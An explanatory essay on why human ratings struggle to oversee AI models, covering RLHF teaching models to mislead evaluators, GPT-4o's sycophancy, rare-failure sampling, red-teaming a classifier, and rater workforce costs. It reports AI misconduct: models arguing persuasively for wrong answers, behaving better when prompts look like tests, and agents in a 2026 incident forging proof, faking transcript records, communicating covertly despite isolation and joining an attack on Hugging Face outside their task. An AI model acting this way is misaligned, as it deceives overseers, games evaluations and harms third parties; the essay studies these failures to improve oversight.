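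The researchers used two reward models for the reading task. They trained one on people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. They didn't have enough human judgements for programming, so they simulated a rater by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests. The simulated verdicts correlated with the students' verdicts almost as strongly as the students' verdicts did with one another (0.59 compared with 0.63).

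Human approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after training, while accuracy barely improved. The table shows how often people approved the model's outputs on questions it got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
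| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In the first of these settings, evaluators misjudged 58.5% of all outputs after the model was trained, which is worse than random guessing. They put in at least as much effort as before. On the reading task, they used the full three minutes both before and after training, and the students spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests.

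The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for its wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to follow, and some of its incorrect programs passed every one of the three to five tests a student had written. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded correctness, the models became more accurate, and their remaining mistakes fooled people far less often.

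Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only two tasks, asked only whether outputs were correct, and didn't compare more and less capable evaluators. In a later reply, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raise a more serious problem. They examined the code and found that the models had been working with too little information.

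During training, the reading model was given only the beginning of each passage. Chandna and colleagues estimated, using GPT-4o's judgement, that the shortened text was insufficient to answer the question in 86–88% of cases. The reward models weren't given the passage at all, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it. When the team repeated the training with Chatbot Arena votes, the model chose the same option, either A or B, in about 98% of its answers. In the programming task, the code truncated roughly a third of the problem descriptions.

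Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training.

In another run, the team kept the newer language model and the reasoning but again shortened the passages and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model couldn't learn to answer correctly, but it may not be the only reason the original model got worse.

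The reply covers one of the three settings and doesn't repeat the human evaluation. Wen and colleagues responded that they limited the information deliberately, because real raters often can't check a long source either. Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper never mentioned this, and they think the reported effects are probably much larger than ordinary RLHF would produce.

The reply doesn't dispute that people approved more wrong answers from the trained models. But the experiment can't show how often normal training has this effect. It better supports the narrower claim that training can make an answer more persuasive without making it more accurate if whatever supplies the reward can't check the answer. The improvement to 72% suggests that giving the judge the relevant information can help more than adding judges who lack it.

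*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top satisfaction rating, but on a test called Marketplace the model used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and technically true but misleading statements.

### What happened when ChatGPT's users supplied the ratings

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI saw this as a safety concern, partly because people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. According to its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

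OpenAI trains its chat models with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It also included changes involving memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations, and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought the clicks had probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy, since users sometimes favor agreeable answers.

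OpenAI's tests before the release had mostly looked good. Its automated evaluations of behavior found no problems, but none of the ones required for a release measured sycophancy. Its safety tests focused on malicious users and on high-stakes subjects such as suicide. The small share of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the users' approval over the testers' impressions and released the model.

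OpenAI had added users' approval to the training and then used it again in the trial to check the result, so if users preferred flattery, a flattering model would have scored better both times. Ziegler and colleagues had warned about this weakness six years earlier. A larger trial of the same kind would have made the company more confident in the wrong decision.

The episode shows that a very large crowd can share a bias, but it is weak evidence of how much harm the clicks did. Adding any new signal could have diluted the main one, and the newer data may also have contributed. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect. Neither account compares the update with a version trained without the clicks, and neither gives the number of clicks or their weight in training.

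Users' clicks may also be more biased than paid raters' judgements. A user who holds a false belief is likely to prefer an answer that agrees with it, whereas a rater reading someone else's conversation may not hold that belief. Shapira and colleagues therefore suspect that models become more sycophantic when people rate answers to their own prompts. The GPT-4o episode fits this idea, but nobody has tested the idea directly. Chandna and colleagues also treat user feedback as importantly different from paid raters' feedback.

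Users also helped to expose the problem. OpenAI finished the release on a Friday, and by Sunday early usage and feedback had shown that something was wrong. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. A click that records whether someone liked one answer can't capture the impression, formed over several conversations, that the model approves of everything.

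Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and block releases over problems with deception, reliability or personality, even when user trials looked good. It promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early, and announce small updates more openly. It also planned to change how it used feedback to favor long-term satisfaction. That might help with flattery that people tire of, but users can stay satisfied with wrong advice for years.

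### Will raters keep up with better models?

Jan Leike, a co-author of the 2017 work behind modern RLHF, worries about mistakes that people can't recognize. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (Leike, 2023), a talk to other researchers, he argues that models can take on harder tasks as AI progresses, but people's ability to evaluate the work doesn't improve with it. He expects RLHF to start failing when the work becomes too difficult for people to evaluate reliably.

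Suppose a rater has time to check 20 steps of a model's work. If the work has 2,000 steps and one is harmful, a rater who checks 20 at random has a 1% chance of seeing it. A hundred raters could divide up the steps and check them all, so a larger workforce helps with this kind of task. It helps much less if every step looks fine by itself and the harm comes from how the steps combine, because then somebody has to understand the work as a whole.

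How well people can evaluate answers depends partly on the time and help they have. The correct answers in Wen and colleagues' reading task came from people with no time limit, so the evaluators, who had three minutes, were failing at something people can do. Developers can pay for more time, better-informed raters or, as Leike recommends, help from AI systems. But mass rating was appealing because judgements were quick, cheap and required no special knowledge, and some of these remedies give up those advantages. Leike's argument is therefore more convincing about ordinary raters working quickly than about what people could do with enough time and help.

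### When is judging easier than producing?

Leike himself is more optimistic. He thinks raters don't need to be as capable as the model, because judging work is usually easier than producing it. Spectators can see who is winning a match without being able to play, and customers can choose a smartphone without being able to build one. Computer scientists believe that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but very hard to find. Leike concedes that there are exceptions, such as cryptography, where encrypting a message is much easier than breaking the encryption.

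People can see who won a chess game without understanding the winning strategy. Smartphone buyers, by contrast, know which phone they prefer but can't tell whether its battery will catch fire in two years. People rating a chatbot are in a similar position to the buyers. They can say which answer they like, and they can recognize an insult or openly criminal instructions, but liking a medical answer doesn't tell them whether it is safe.

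Leike points out that if someone identifies the faulty line in a program and an input that makes it fail, confirming the bug takes much less work than finding it. Confirming that a program has no bugs is much harder, because it can pass any number of tests and still have one. The students in Wen and colleagues' study approved faulty programs for this reason. Many safety judgements are similar. One harmful consequence is enough to show that an answer is unsafe, but to call it safe, a rater has to rule out all the harmful consequences they can't see.

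Judging an answer may be no easier than writing one when raters learn the results late or never. Leike doubts that people have a reliable way to tell which economic policies are good. The psychiatrists who scored answers about mental health had the same problem on a smaller scale.

Judging an answer can be easier than producing one and still be too hard for the rater. Reviewing a large program is quicker than writing it, but it can still take a skilled engineer days, and a rater may have only ten minutes. Training can also make a rater's rules of thumb unreliable. For example, trusting answers that quote a source may work on ordinary answers, but it stops working once the model has learned to produce quotations whether or not they are real.

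### Measuring what raters miss

Leike describes a way to test whether raters can judge a particular kind of work. A developer takes a real answer and has a person or an AI system introduce a subtle flaw. Some raters see the original and others see the altered version, without knowing which they have, and the developer counts how many find the flaw. The test works even when nobody knows whether the original was perfect, because the developer knows the altered version is worse.

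Developers could plant errors in answers to estimate how often all the raters miss the same mistake, which they can't learn from agreement between raters. If raters catch 90% of planted errors in travel advice but only 20% in advice about drug interactions, the developer has good reason not to train on their ratings of drug advice, however many it collects.

Leike found that flaws written by people were sometimes too easy to spot, and a member of his audience pointed out that evaluators might learn to recognize signs of tampering instead of the error itself. The results also cover only the kinds of flaw that somebody thought to plant, and a model under training may produce others.

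## Which failures never come before a rater?

Planting errors in answers measures how often raters miss mistakes they see, but it can't measure mistakes in outputs that nobody reads. A model may fail so rarely that no failure appears in any sample raters could feasibly review. It may also behave well only when a prompt looks like a test, or do harm through a series of actions too long for anyone to follow.

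### How many clean outputs rule out a rare failure?

Suppose a model produces a dangerous output with probability $p$ each time someone uses it. The chance that $n$ independent outputs are all safe is $(1-p)^n$, which is very close to $e^{-pn}$ when $p$ is small. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below $p$, a developer needs a clean sample so large that it would occur at most 5% of the time if the rate were really $p$:

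$$e^{-pn} \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 20}{p} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

The table shows the cost if a rater takes two minutes per output and earns $20 an hour.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean outputs needed | Hours of rating | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 100 | $2,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 10,000 | $200,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 100,000 | $2 million |
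| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 10 million | $200 million |

Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million in one version of the model would take 50 people a year of full-time work, with each output rated once. The developer has to start again after retraining the model.

These figures also assume perfect raters. If raters notice only half of the dangerous outputs, the developer needs twice as many clean outputs. False alarms are a bigger problem. Raters who wrongly flag 1 safe output in 100 would raise about 30,000 false alarms in a set of 3 million outputs that might contain only three real failures.

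Failures too rare to come before a rater still matter because people use these models so much. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues point out that evaluations typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. At a billion queries a day, a failure rate of one in a million means a thousand daily failures.

Rare failures are also nearly absent from training data. The 1.4 million comparisons that Meta collected for Llama 2 contain at most 2.8 million outputs. In a random sample of that size, a one-in-a-million failure would appear about three times, which is very little for a reward model to learn from.

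### Paying people to hunt for failures

Developers can find rare failures with much less effort if people look for them deliberately, as Meta's red team did. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, tested how reliable a system could become this way. They used injuries in fiction as a stand-in for catastrophes. Their system read three sentences of a story and had to add another without introducing a physical injury to any character. One language model wrote candidate sentences, and a smaller model, the classifier, estimated the probability that each one involved an injury and rejected the risky ones.

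Contractors labelled about 166,000 story snippets to train a baseline classifier. They then attacked it by writing snippets that they considered injurious but the classifier scored below 5%, which added 1,492 snippets to the training data. GPT-3's paraphrases of these added another 12,514. Finally, contractors added 4,904 by rewriting snippets with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the score. The researchers removed an equal number of ordinary snippets each time, so a larger dataset can't explain any improvement.

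Contractors took about twice as long to find a failure in the final classifier as in the baseline. The average time rose from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool, and from 20 to 44 minutes without it.

Training on the attacks made no measurable difference on ordinary text. Contractors labelled another 100,033 snippets at least twice each and judged 2,447 of them injurious. The baseline classifier and the final one each missed two of these, so more than 200,000 judgements were too few to show whether the extra training had helped.

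Both classifiers missed so few injuries largely because the researchers set a very strict threshold. The system rejected any snippet with more than about a 0.2% estimated chance of injury, so it also threw out around a quarter of the harmless ones. Raters liked the filtered stories about as much as the unfiltered ones, because a story can continue in many ways. A chatbot that refused a quarter of harmless requests would be much less useful.

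The team estimated that finding one failure of the baseline classifier by random sampling would require labelling about 30,000 snippets and cost around $10,000. A contractor with the tool could find one for about $8. Most of this saving came from searching deliberately, since contractors without the tool took only seven minutes longer to find a failure.

The failures contractors found were mostly borderline, such as a sentence implying that somebody had died earlier. The researchers had asked them to push the classifier's score as low as possible while keeping the text injurious, and the easiest way was to make the injury ambiguous. After the paper was published, one of the researchers spent about 40 minutes with the tool and produced a passage in which a man's eyes exploded and he died instantly. The classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of being injurious, low enough to pass.

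The researchers later said that they had fallen well short of their goal of a system that never produced an injury, as far as they could tell. They regretted the positive tone of their first announcement. They didn't rule out the approach, because some of their own choices could explain the weak result. For example, they updated the classifier only once while collecting the tool-assisted attacks, which let contractors reuse the same tricks.

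### Forecasting failures from smaller samples

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, try to predict rare failures before anyone has seen one. Their method uses a query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer will show a particular behavior. If a model refuses a dangerous request 9,999 times in 10,000, a rater who reads one answer will almost certainly see a refusal. Developers can estimate the remaining chance by sampling many answers, or calculate directly how likely the model is to write a specified harmful text.

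The riskiest queries matter most, and a larger set of queries will usually include riskier ones. If $Q(n)$ is the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ exceeds, the researchers find that for large $n$ it roughly follows

$$-\log Q(n) = C\,n^{-k}$$

They fit the constants $C$ and $k$ to the ten riskiest queries in a small test, then extend the curve to the number of queries expected in real use. Suppose the riskiest query in a typical hundred has an elicitation probability of 1 in a million ($10^{-6}$), and the riskiest in a thousand has 1 in 10,000 ($10^{-4}$). The exponent shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase in queries, so the forecast is about 1 in 460 for the riskiest of 10,000 queries and 1 in 60 for the riskiest of 100,000. A rater who read one answer to each of the first thousand queries would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong.

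Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two Claude models and the base models they came from. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. That is accurate enough to warn a developer of a problem, but if the forecast is 1%, the true risk could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%. In their main test of the riskiest query, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give developers false confidence.

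The forecasts assume that real queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, so they can miss a new kind of request or an attacker who adapts. Most of the experiments also measured the probability of a specific text or keyword, such as "bleach" in instructions for making chlorine gas. Someone has to know what the failure looks like before the method can forecast it.

Another approach is to make failures more common, then correct for the increase when estimating their rate. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes how to alter a model's internal activity so that it writes harmful outputs more often. The researchers then weight each harmful output by how likely the original model was to write it, relative to the altered one. For example, if 10% of the altered model's outputs are harmful, and each is 10,000 times as likely as under the original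 model, the original failure rate is about 1 in 100,000. Researchers can then estimate that rate from thousands of judgements instead of hundreds of thousands.

Evidence from an altered model is less reliable if that model fails in different ways from the original. In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) measured this problem by collecting a billion short responses from a small model and searching them automatically for behaviors such as swearing. Some of these behaviors occurred only once in 100,000 responses. The researchers then compared the real examples with those from methods that need less computation.

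None of the methods produced representative examples efficiently. Prompts that encouraged the behavior produced many examples, but these remained unrepresentative even when the researchers used more computing to choose the prompts. Training the model on real examples eventually worked better, but the researchers first had to find those examples by ordinary sampling. Raters who judge failures produced by the more efficient methods may therefore see versions that the model would seldom write in normal use.

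### Models that behave differently in tests

Language models can sometimes recognize test prompts, and researchers have found that some models behave better when a prompt looks like a test. This can happen without any plan to deceive, because test prompts often have an artificial style and training can link that style to careful answers.

Ratings can't distinguish a safe model from one that is safe only on prompts that look like tests if raters see only those prompts. If one model never gave dangerous advice and another gave it in 5% of real conversations but never in an apparent test, their test outputs would be equally safe. Raters would approve of both, and their ratings would give a reward model no basis for scoring either higher. More raters wouldn't help, and neither would the $3/p$ rule, because a sample with no failures bounds the failure rate only for the kind of prompt it contains.

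More realistic tests help. If 2% of test prompts pass for real use, the second model fails in 0.1% of test outputs, and a developer needs about 3,000 outputs to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure. But the developer doesn't know whether the true share is 2% or zero. Raters can also review real conversations after release, but by then users have already received the bad advice.

Correcting the failures that appear in tests may not solve the problem. After raters mark down a dangerous answer, a model can earn a higher score by behaving better everywhere or only in tests it can recognize, and both changes produce the outputs raters want to see.

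AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking many actions with software tools, have already adapted their behavior to what they expected an evaluation to check. In July 2026, OpenAI gave agents a test called ExploitGym, in which they had to break into software through a specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data as proof. According to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, some of the tasks were accidentally impossible, and within hours the agents had worked out how to forge the proof (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). But they thought a forged proof was unusable, because they expected the scorer to read the record of their actions and disqualify them.

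OpenAI hadn't set up any such check, but the agents still tried to falsify their records. About 7% of the transcripts that METR examined contained faked actions or results. All the fakes it found were small trials, and the agents' written reasoning was about fooling an automated scorer, not people, so the case doesn't show a model pretending to be safe in front of its testers. But a rater who judged those transcripts would have been relying on a record that the agents had learned to alter.

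### What it takes to review an agent's work

Early raters could read a whole chatbot answer in a minute or two, but agents can now do much longer pieces of work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures how long a software task, timed by how long a human expert takes, an agent is predicted to have a 50% chance of completing. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated this horizon at about one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and just over five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, though a later correction lowered recent estimates by up to 20%. By May, its estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, the limit of what its tasks could reliably measure.

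If a reviewer could check 16 hours of expert work in a tenth of that time, each output would still take 96 minutes. Reviewing the 3 million outputs needed to rule out a one-in-a-million failure would then cost $96 million at $20 an hour, and people qualified to review such work would charge more.

The time horizon is only a rough guide to how much there is to review, because it measures the task's difficulty, not the length of the agent's record. Its growth is also hard to interpret. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that AI systems progress from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks much more easily than from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI and Google data that AI systems can handle only much shorter tasks in real work than the chart suggests. If so,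 typical runs are easier to review than these figures imply, but the longest runs are still a problem.

The ExploitGym incident shows how much material a review may have to cover. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through a shared software repository. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to find out how the test was scored.

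Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long and many containing millions of tokens. Wen and colleagues' study assumed that a person reads 5,000 tokens in 15 minutes. At that speed, a transcript of 2 million tokens would take 100 hours to read, and 1,300 of that length would take 130,000 hours.

The investigators therefore had AI agents do most of the reading, using about $400,000 worth of computing. The agents produced over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators could check only some of it. One agent overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. METR says a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these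 errors, but that nobody could have done a similar investigation in six days without AI help.

Reading a few complete transcripts wouldn't have been enough either, because the agents had divided up the work. One agent found working Hugging Face passwords or keys online and posted them for the others. It later discovered how to make the company's server reveal unrelated data, a second agent confirmed the method, and hundreds more began using it. Some agents deliberately risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. A rater who saw only one of those runs might have recorded a failed task and missed the run's part in the attack.

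The misconduct wasn't especially hard to recognize once someone found the right passage, because agents had often written in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task and then joined it anyway. But raters first needed to know which of the billions of tokens to read, so better judgement alone would not have been enough.

The incident was unusual in scale, but according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR had already documented 44 cases of similar behavior, in which agents acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results.

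### Can feedback prevent failures that nobody rated?

Raters may not need to see every failure, because training on some outputs changes how a model behaves elsewhere. A model trained to refuse help with one poison will probably refuse help with a similar one. InstructGPT, for example, could often follow instructions in languages other than English and answer questions about code, though both were rare in its training data.

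Redwood's project offers some evidence that safety training can carry over too. Training the classifier on handwritten attacks and paraphrases made it harder to beat with the rewriting tool, even before it had trained on any examples made with that tool. The final classifier also caught most of the attacks contractors had designed against earlier versions.

However, the researchers on the same project suspected that the classifier had partly learned to recognize the style of the attacks, without becoming much better at detecting injuries in general. When they replaced the strict threshold with an ordinary one of 50%, the classifier accepted more than 99% of a separate set of tool-assisted snippets, most of which contractors had labelled injurious. It had apparently learned very little from those attacks. A larger model might have learned more, so the result is better evidence about that classifier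 than about how well feedback can generalize.

Training can also carry over in ways developers don't want. An OpenAI researcher told METR's investigators that some agents had learned during training to cooperate with other agents, which could explain why they accepted requests from strangers on the message board. The investigators didn't test this explanation. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, but the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was publicly available. OpenAI had turned off the separate filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests, so the attack shows what training alone failed to prevent.

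Even successful generalization is hard to confirm. If ratings of common failures reduced a rare one from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 million, checking this by random sampling would require 300 million outputs with no failures. Developers can run a test that needs fewer outputs by leaving a whole category of failure out of training and seeing whether it becomes less common anyway. If training on insults and fraud also reduces dangerous medical advice, the developer has some reason to expect improvement in other categories. But the left-out cases are also tests, so they can't show how a model behaves when nothing about the prompt looks like a test.

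## What limits the size and quality of a rater workforce?

Developers can now buy ordinary ratings in almost any quantity. At crowdworker wages, a million quick comparisons cost less than a million dollars. Finding people who can judge specialist answers is harder, and telling whether they are judging carefully is harder still.

### The workforce in 2026

Developers hire many of their raters through intermediaries such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor. Mercor places tens of thousands of experts with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026).

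Estimates of the total workforce vary widely. ITPro's *Global demand for this one AI role has skyrocketed 283%* reports that Deel, a company that sells hiring services, counted more than 70,000 "AI trainers" at over 600 organizations. About 58% were in the US, 7.2% in India and 4.6% in the Philippines. The count includes everyone from basic annotators to medical experts, so not all of them are raters.

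The suppliers' own numbers are much larger. Josh Dzieza's *You Could Be Next* (2026), a feature based on interviews with more than 30 workers, reports that Scale claims to have over 700,000 graduates. Surge says it has hundreds of thousands of gig workers, according to *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish article in Dagens PS on pay in the industry. These companies sell access to workers, so they have a reason to count everyone who has signed up. Mercor has more than 100,000 experts in its network, but only about 30,000 work in a given week.

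Even those 30,000 seem to work part-time. Mercor pays them more than $4 million a day in total, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That is about $930 per person per week, or roughly nine hours' work at Mercor's stated average of $105 an hour (CBS News, *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs*).

The work has changed since the first chatbots. *Feeding the machine*, an article on the history of the industry, points out that judging medical advice takes medical training. Dzieza adds that by early 2025 AI companies were worried that training on general ratings produced chatbots that sounded clever but were too unreliable to be useful. Programming was the exception, because software can automatically check whether code works. The companies therefore began paying professionals to write tests for other kinds of work.

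On one project that Dzieza describes, hundreds of people wrote prompts, each with an ideal answer and a rubric defining what made it ideal. Each task took several hours, and other workers then reviewed the results. Some clients want only prompts that their model can't yet handle, and these are getting harder to write. Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician who trains models for Surge, told reporters that he writes problems he is sure no model will solve for two years, then watches the latest ChatGPT solve them in half an hour.

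Mercor's chief executive says AI companies want three to four times as many experts as Mercor can supply. He has an interest in saying so, but the high advertised rates for experts suggest a real shortage.

Those rates are a poor guide to what most workers earn. *The AI Training Rate Card*, by the job board AITraining.jobs, analyzed nearly 4,000 advertised roles in December 2026. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, surveyed 160 US data workers.

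| Group | Hourly pay | Who supplied the figure |
|---|---|---|
| US data workers, median | $15 | AWU-CWA and TechEquity, which campaign for better conditions |
| AI trainers worldwide | $15–20 for 30% of them, $50–75 for 19%, over $100 for 6% | Deel, which sells hiring services |
| Average AI trainer | $31 | Mercor, using data from job sites |
| Average Mercor contractor | $105 | Mercor |
| Safety testing, median for roles open to US residents | $90 | AITraining.jobs, which advertises such jobs |

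The average claimed on Mercor's website has also changed, from $86 in January, according to Fortune (2026), to $111 later. Rates for the same kind of work differ even more between suppliers. For roles in law, medicine and finance open to US residents, Surge advertised a median of $300 an hour and a smaller company, Volga Partners, advertised $24.

Many workers also spend unpaid time waiting for tasks. In the union survey, 66% waited at least three hours a week, and only 30% received any pay for waiting. Someone who works the survey's median of 29 paid hours at $15 an hour and waits another eight hours unpaid averages $11.76 an hour.

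### What a million comparisons cost

OpenAI's WebGPT, a 2021 model that searched the web and answered questions with citations, is a good example of careful rating. Most of its raters had at least an undergraduate degree. The raters had to pass a trial that the researchers checked by hand, and they worked from a 17-page manual. Each comparison took them ten minutes on average, even with the model's citations.

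A faster rater might take two minutes per comparison. At that speed, a million comparisons would take about 33,000 hours, compared with about 167,000 at WebGPT's speed. The table shows what these hours would cost at two wages, one at the top of Deel's most common pay band and one close to Mercor's average.

| Time per comparison | At $20 an hour | At $100 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | $0.67 million | $3.3 million |
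| 10 minutes | $3.3 million | $16.7 million |

For $3.3 million, a developer can buy a million quick judgements from experts or a million slow ones from ordinary raters. The slow judgements are probably better when the rater can check an answer against its sources, and the expert judgements when the rater has to know the subject already. The same money would instead buy about 8,300 expert rubrics, if each takes four hours to write.

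These figures cover wages only. Mercor's gross revenue was about $2 billion a year in June 2026, according to Bianet, a Turkish news site. The $4 million a day paid to contractors comes to about $1.5 billion a year. If the two figures are comparable, clients pay roughly a third more than the contractors receive.

Careless work can add more to the cost than the intermediary does. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) tested how well people and language models can tell whether "they" means one person or several. It had to discard the work of 23 of its 41 crowdworkers but still pay all of them, which raised the cost of 100 usable answers from $40.98 to $93.33. Local students cost $68.75 per 100 answers and seemed more accurate, although the sample was too small to be sure. If a developer had to discard the same share of crowdwork, a million usable quick comparisons from the cheapest option in the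 table would cost $1.5 million instead of $0.67 million.

Even the most expensive option costs less than 1% of Mercor's annual revenue. At its average wage, Mercor's daily payments cover about 38,000 hours of work, enough for a million two-minute comparisons. If a large developer lacks good safety ratings, the reason is therefore probably not a shortage of money or of people in general.

### How developers check raters

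Quality control begins with screening tests like those used for InstructGPT and WebGPT. Large suppliers automate much of this stage. At Mercor, an AI system interviews applicants and staff review the results. Bianet reports that Mercor claims to accept 1–2% of applicants, and that interviews of this kind analyse applicants' speech, including pace and filler words. Fluent speakers aren't necessarily careful readers, so a low acceptance rate doesn't show that the screening selects good raters.

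Once raters have started, developers can check their work by mixing in items with known answers. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), a study of AI-assisted labelling, used four examples on which earlier annotators had agreed very strongly as test questions. Someone guessing at random on four questions with two options each has a 1 in 16 chance of getting them all right, so a long project needs many more. Such questions are also easy by design, so they catch people who aren't reading but reveal little about how anyone handles a difficult case. If the earlier annotators shared a mistake, the test would penalize raters who answered correctly.

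Developers can show a rater the same comparison twice, some time apart, to see whether the answer changes. They can also give some comparisons to several raters, or to an expert, and measure how often the answers agree. They then use the results to retrain raters, drop them or adjust their pay.

### When no answer is known to be correct

These checks work less well for preferences. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that a rater who chooses the less popular of two outputs may simply have a different opinion. The company can't judge raters by how well the trained model performs either, because the training data mixes the work of many people.

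In their model, a rater judges a share $\eta$ of comparisons carefully and picks at random on the rest. If an expert judges the same comparisons, then

$$P(\text{rater and expert agree}) = \frac{1+\bar{c}\,\eta}{2}, \qquad \bar{c} = \text{average of } 4\left(p-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)\left(p_e-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

where $p$ is the chance that a careful rater picks output A and $p_e$ is the chance that the expert does. Suppose that both are 70% on every comparison, which makes $\bar{c}$ equal to 0.16. A rater who is always careful then agrees with the expert 58% of the time, and one who guesses on a fifth of comparisons agrees 56.4% of the time. To tell these two raters apart reliably, the expert would have to check about 10,000 comparisons.

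Liu and colleagues also calculated the minimum number of checks needed, assuming that the checker knows what share of people prefer each output. For three of the four real datasets they examined, reducing the errors to a reasonable level would still take 100 to 500 checks per rater. The fourth needed far fewer because most of its comparisons had a clear winner. If a rater makes 1,000 comparisons a week, an expert might have to redo a few hundred of them. The company might as well hire the expert to do the rating, but it would then need a way to check the expert's work.

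The researchers recommend repeated items instead. If $\delta$ describes how often a careful person's answer changes for no particular reason, then

$$P(\text{same answer twice}) = \frac{1+(1-\delta)\,\eta}{2}$$

When $\delta$ is 0.1, the careful rater gives the same answer to a repeated item 95% of the time, and the rater who guesses on a fifth of comparisons gives the same answer 86% of the time. About 100 repeated items are enough to tell the two apart. This check doesn't require knowing the correct answers, because it compares each rater's answers only with that rater's own earlier ones.

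This is a large saving, but the method measures raters' attention, not their accuracy. A rater who always picks the longer answer is perfectly consistent, and so is one who believes a common medical myth. The method is good at finding random mistakes, which extra raters would cancel out anyway, but it misses the errors that raters share, which adding more raters doesn't fix.

Tying pay to these checks gives raters a reason to take more care. Liu and colleagues compare a bonus for passing a threshold with pay that rises steadily with measured quality. Both do worse than an ideal contract in which the company can see exactly how careful each rater is, but adding checks narrows the gap faster when pay rises steadily. Quadrupling the number of checks then cuts the gap to about a quarter of its size, compared with slightly less than half under the threshold bonus. With the threshold bonus, a rater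 who is sure to pass gains nothing from taking more care.

That result is mathematical and assumes raters weigh only pay against effort. In practice, a bonus encourages whatever the check measures. If the check is agreement with other raters, a rater who notices a danger the others missed will earn more by ignoring it.

### What goes wrong as projects grow

Large projects often pressure raters to work faster. Nearly every Mercor worker Dzieza interviewed said that as projects went on, the demands increased while the time allowed and the pay fell. A retail expert's target fell from eight hours per task to five, then three and a half. Another worker turned off the time-tracking software and finished tasks unpaid, because he had seen colleagues admit to going over the target and disappear from the project the next day. His recorded times were therefore too short, which made the target look realistic.

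In the union survey, more than half of the workers with set task times felt the times were often too short to do the task accurately. Eighty-seven percent said they regularly got tasks they weren't adequately trained for.

Raters on large projects also have a harder time getting unclear instructions explained. A communications expert told Bianet that team leaders rarely answered questions about changing guidelines, and that some had posted notices telling workers not to message them. One of Dzieza's interviewees said he or she asked for guidance and received a picture of a corgi rolling its eyes, captioned "Use your judgment." Raters who rely on their own judgment will interpret the same rule in different ways.

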